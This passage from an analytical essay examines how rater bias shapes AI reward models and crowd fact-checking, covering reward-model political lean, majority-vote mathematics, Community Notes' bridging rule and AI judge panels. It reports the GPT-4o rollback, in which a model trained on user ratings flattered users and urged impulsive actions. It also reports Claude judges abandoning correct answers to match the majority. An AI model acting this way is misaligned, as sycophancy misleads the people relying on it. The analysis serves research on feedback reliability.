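| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The "truthful" models leaned left most strongly on labor unions, where many disagreements are about values. If learning facts made the models favor the left because the left is right about more facts, we would expect an especially strong effect on climate change, where one side more often disputes the science. The result on unions makes this explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out.

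The lean might also come from the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, along with many variations on the question, and checked how the models scored every possible answer. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

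To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both base models on identical data. The difference between the reward models shrank during training but remained after 77,000 comparisons, and was mostly gone after about 100,000. Another team's reward models still showed a large difference after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's training method preserves more of the base model. So two developers could use the same choices from the same raters and still get reward models with different values.

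This experiment shows that base models can pass on values, but it didn't test whether they pass on a political lean. Llama's reward models favored words about authority and fairness, while Gemma's favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity, and these differences don't correspond neatly to left and right. Fulay and colleagues also cite earlier research in which base models leaned right and moved left only after further training. Even if a base model doesn't favor the left when it writes, it might still associate true statements with left-leaning ones, perhaps because both appear in similar kinds of text.

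Elle compared seven public reward models with American survey answers. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, and they matched people with strong political views less closely than they matched many other groups. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple left-wing lean. Elle's set appears to include two of the three ordinary reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested, so the choice of models may not explain why the two studies' results differ.

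But the two methods measure different things. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two opposing statements a reward model scored higher. Elle turned each reward model's scores into a spread of answers and compared it with the spread of answers within each group. By Elle's measure, a reward model that favored the left only slightly each time would resemble a group whose members were divided. Neither study recorded what the people who produced the preference data believed, so we can't infer their politics from the reward models' scores.

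### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

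The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and probably made the sycophancy worse.

This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. The explanation is still plausible, because someone who gives a thumbs-up is usually rating an answer to her own question, often with no alternative to compare it with. If she is angry with her boss and the model tells her she is right to be, her approval may reflect how welcome the answer was more than its quality.

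The ratings also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. But if users approve of answers that agree with them, sycophancy will look like an improvement in such a test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users' response was good. It had no test for sycophancy at the time and has since said it will add one.

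In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice has consequences the user can see. Someone who quits her job because a chatbot praised her business plan may rate its answer differently a year later. The change will help less with false beliefs that never cause the user any trouble, such as a mistaken view of a distant war, because she may be just as satisfied with the answer a year later.

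## Can a mixed pool of raters cancel out its members' biases?

Raters with no leanings are hard to find, but developers can recruit raters whose leanings differ. If the true answer suits half of the raters and displeases the other half, the two groups' biases may offset each other, so that most raters vote for the true answer.

### A model of a divided pool

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when this works. Each rater chooses between a true answer and a false one. The log-odds that she chooses the true one are *t* + *b* if it suits her and *t* − *b* if it doesn't. Here *t* is the truth advantage and *b* is the strength of her bias, whether that comes from a prior belief or a stake. Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of

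S(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The model assumes that bias shifts a rater's choices without making truth matter less to her, which roughly fits what Pfänder and Altay found for news.

Suppose *t* is 0.5 and *b* is 1. A rater then picks the true answer 82% of the time when it suits her and 38% of the time when it doesn't. A neutral rater, with *b* = 0, picks it 62% of the time. If the true answer suits a share *p* of the pool, its share of the votes is

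*p* × 82% + (1 − *p*) × 38%.

A balanced pool gives the truth 60% of its votes, almost as many as neutral raters would. The truth loses its majority when *p* falls below about 28%.

A balanced pool favors the truth for any positive *t*, however biased its members are. Since S(−*x*) = 1 − S(*x*), the truth's share of the votes is

½ × [S(*t* + *b*) + S(*t* − *b*)] = ½ + ½ × [S(*b* + *t*) − S(*b* − *t*)].

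S rises as *x* rises, and *b* + *t* is larger than *b* − *t*, so the last bracket is positive and the total is more than one half. But the margin shrinks as the bias grows, because strong partisans vote for their own side almost regardless of the truth.

| Bias (*b*) | True answer suits her | True answer doesn't suit her | Balanced pool | Truth loses its majority when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
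| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | never |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 28% |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 43% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% | 47% |

With very biased raters, then, even a slightly uneven pool can give the falsehood a majority.

Equal numbers of raters on each side aren't enough if one side is much more biased than the other. Suppose two equally large groups judge a true claim, one with a bias of 1 toward it and the other with a bias of 2 against it. The first group votes for the claim 82% of the time and the second 18%, so the overall vote is tied. In general, the true claim keeps its majority only if the bias against it exceeds the bias toward it by less than 2*t*.

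Counting votes causes some of the loss. If the developer could average the raters' log-odds instead, *t* + *b* and *t* − *b* would average to *t*, so equal and opposite biases would cancel completely. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer might recover part of the loss, if both sides use the scale the same way.

### More votes can make things worse

The 60% in a balanced pool is the chance that one randomly chosen rater is right. A majority of several raters is right more often, because individual mistakes tend to average out. But when the average rater is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority tends to be wrong more often than a single rater. The table shows how often the majority is right in the model with *b* = 1, assuming raters vote independently.

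| Votes per question | Balanced pool | Pool in which the truth suits 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 47% |
| 3 | 64% | 45% |
| 101 | 98% | 24% |

A developer who looked only at single votes could miss the difference between the two pools. Suppose 80% of a pool leans left and 20% leans right, and the truth favors the left on half of the questions and the right on the other half. Single votes are right 73% of the time on the first half and 47% on the second, which averages to 60%, the same as in the balanced pool. But with 101 votes per question, the lopsided pool's majority is right on nearly all of the first half and only 24% of the second. That is about 62% overall, compared with 98% for the balanced pool.

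A reward model trained on many raters' choices behaves more like a vote among many raters than like one rater's judgment. If 53% of raters prefer the false answer, collecting more data from the same pool will only make the reward model more likely to favor it.

Balanced pools also need more votes when their members are more biased. At *b* = 3, matching the reliability of 101 raters at *b* = 1 would take roughly 1,800 randomly chosen raters. Recruiting exactly equal numbers from each side would cut this to under 400, because random samples vary in how balanced they are.

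### Can a crowd match professional fact-checkers?

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested balanced crowds on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Each of 1,128 Americans rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207.

The fact-checkers often disagreed. The average correlation between two of them was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.56 for political articles. When laypeople could see who had published an article, the average rating from a party-balanced group of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66.

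Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match professionals. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than one fact-checker's opinion. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the others would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. The crowd came close to that without doing any research. At the study's pay rates, ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

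The crowd also separated true articles from the rest fairly well. If we picked one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that most did not, the average rating from 26 laypeople would be higher for the true one 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed. Individual participants often misjudged articles, so the accuracy came from averaging their ratings.

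Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did, but not significantly more than balanced crowds. So including both parties reduced accuracy only slightly. A one-party crowd could still be unsafe, because good overall agreement could hide errors on stories its members disliked.

Choosing only raters with more political knowledge or higher reflection scores didn't significantly improve crowds of 26 either, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement. The model would predict something similar, since raters with a higher *t* give the truth a larger margin, so fewer are needed.

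Allen and colleagues expected partisan biases to be roughly symmetric and therefore to cancel out. They note that their study benefited from taking place in a country with two parties of similar size, and warn that elsewhere a majority might rate falsehoods about a minority group as true. They assigned articles to raters at random, and thought that systems where people choose what to rate could be easier to manipulate.

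### Raters who choose what to check

Twitter's Birdwatch, launched in 2021, let volunteers choose which tweets to flag as misleading. They also wrote notes to correct those tweets and rated one another's notes. The program was later renamed Community Notes, and Twitter is now called X.

*Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, by Martel, Allen and colleagues, cites earlier research in which participants were more likely to flag posts from the other party and to rate their own side's notes highly. Many of the flags were still justified. MIT Sloan reports that of 57 flagged tweets examined by professional fact-checkers, 86% were rated misleading by at least one of them. This test is lenient because it required only one fact-checker, and it doesn't show how many misleading tweets participants left unflagged because they liked them.

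Martel and colleagues wanted to know whether the most partisan volunteers do more harm than good. They asked 2,380 Americans to scroll through headlines, flag any they thought false and explain why, and they also analyzed data from Community Notes. More politically motivated people were more active and more biased in what they flagged, but they were at least as good at flagging false content instead of true content. (This is a working paper that had not gone through peer review.)

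In the model's terms, these people have a larger *b* but an equal or larger *t*. Doubling *b* from 1 to 2 lowers a balanced pool's support for the truth from 60% to 55%, but doubling *t* as well raises it to 61%. If both sides are present, a developer who excludes committed partisans might therefore lose good raters for no gain. If each side checks only the other's claims, a pool missing one side will leave the remaining side's claims unchecked.

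### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Birdwatch originally displayed a note when a large enough majority rated it helpful, so whichever side had more raters could decide the outcome. In February 2022, Twitter replaced this with a *bridging* rule, which favors notes that appeal to raters who usually disagree. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain the formula that it uses to predict each rating:

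rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The term μ is the overall tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency. The rater and the note have positions *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ on a scale of viewpoints, and the product of these is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The basic rule publishes a note if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

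The system infers raters' positions from their ratings, without data on which party they support. It places raters close together when they rate the same notes the same way.

As an example, suppose 90 raters sit at +1 and 10 at −1, all equally lenient, and μ is 0.2. (The real system also pulls its estimates towards zero when ratings are scarce.)

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the larger side | 90 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
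| "Helpful" ratings from the smaller side | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Overall share | 91% | 70% |
| Average of the two sides, minus μ (*i*ₙ) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Published under an 84% majority rule? | Yes | No |
| Published under the bridging rule? | No | Yes |

The rule doesn't require equal numbers of raters on each side, which makes it attractive for a lopsided pool. It does need enough ratings from both sides, and raters who have rated some of the same items, to estimate who usually disagrees with whom.

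*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the change. Raters and notes became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people who took part in both periods. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but they followed the division between the camps less closely. The bridging rule also left more notes without a verdict than the majority rule did. The platform changed in other ways during this time, so the new rule may not have caused all of these differences.

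It is less clear whether the notes got better. Ten independent evaluators scored a sample of 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The average score was 15.5 before and 28.8 after, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The evaluators were also rating how helpful the notes were, not whether they were true.

Requiring agreement can keep accurate notes from appearing. *Community Notes* (2025), which examines participation in different languages, cites a report on election misinformation in which 74% of accurate notes never got enough agreement to appear. Some published notes disappear later. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the algorithm without ratings from people whose views differed from those of the notes' usual supporters, and the notes that had disappeared gained the most in estimated helpfulness. The excluded raters may have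 spotted real faults, or they may have voted down notes they disliked.

Truong and colleagues counted the algorithm's mistakes using simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm withheld about 1% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it withheld more than 40% in every condition, though the simulations also differed in other ways, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole increase. The algorithm made fewer errors when raters tended to rate notes from the other side and more when they kept to their own, which is a reason to assign items to raters instead of letting them choose.

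The simulated system was also easy to sabotage. No helpful notes were published if about 12% of raters consistently marked them down. Real saboteurs may be less consistent, but putting extra weight on agreement between raters who usually disagree still gives a determined minority something close to a veto.

### Juries for AI debates

Carro and colleagues used the debates about unfamiliar science described earlier to test whether several judges do better than one. For the voting test, they simulated juries by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting the votes each group would have cast. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards.

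These gains of 19 points are larger than the gains for individual judges mostly because majority voting amplifies the debates' effect on individuals. Among the 216 people in the groups, 19.9% changed from wrong to right and 6.9% from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points. When people are right about half the time, a majority vote of three multiplies any small improvement by about 1.5, which would turn 13 points into 19.5.

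Weighting votes by confidence added little. It got two more groups right than simple voting did, both before and after the debate. On political questions it could do harm, since Gawronski and colleagues found larger threshold gaps among more confident people.

The groups' accuracy depended heavily on their starting beliefs. Where most members began with the true general view of the subject, debate raised accuracy from 67% to 83%. Where most began with the false view, it raised accuracy from 19% to 42%. Debate helped these groups at least as much, but most of them still gave the wrong verdict, as the model predicts when a pool is too biased against the truth.

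Discussion between judges did not improve their accuracy. In a separate test, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict and then talked it over for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Six people changed from a wrong verdict to the right one, and seven changed from right to wrong.

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, which they instructed to hold either the true or the false general view. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and those with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% in panels of seven. Forcing the judges to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

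The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, among judges whose answer was in the minority, 11.1% of those who were right gave up their answer, while 27.8% of those who were wrong corrected theirs. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. We can't tell whether mixing models or mixing personas caused the reversal. The judges with the false view in the uniform panels may also just have followed their prompts more stubbornly.

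### Errors that don't cancel

Biases cancel only if they point in different directions. If every rater shares a misconception, the true answer suits none of them, so *p* is zero. In the model with *b* = 1, each rater is right 38% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 raters is right less than 1% of the time. A bridging rule doesn't help, because a falsehood that appeals to both sides looks just like a helpful note. Comparing the crowd with fact-checkers would reveal the problem only if the fact-checkers didn't share the misconception.

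A pool that is balanced on one belief can be lopsided on another. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and allowed raters to differ in two ways instead of one. The first dimension was political, from left to right. The second was largely independent of the first, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second dimension improved predictions of ratings that weren't used to fit the model.

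X's algorithm places people on a single line, so it can't detect when a note appeals to people who differ in their trust in institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also divided raters little by institutional trust, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful anyway, but the single-line model treats a note that one group values and another distrusts as less appealing in general.

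The same thing could happen in a rater pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. If 80% of each party distrusts health agencies, the pool could be evenly split on taxes, but on a question where the agencies are right, distrust would bias four in five raters toward the wrong answer. With the earlier numbers, only 47% of raters would choose the true answer.

To catch this, a developer could ask raters how likely they think a claim is to be true before showing them the answers, then balance the pool on that belief instead of party. This requires enough people on each side, and there may be too few who know better when nearly everyone holds the misconception.
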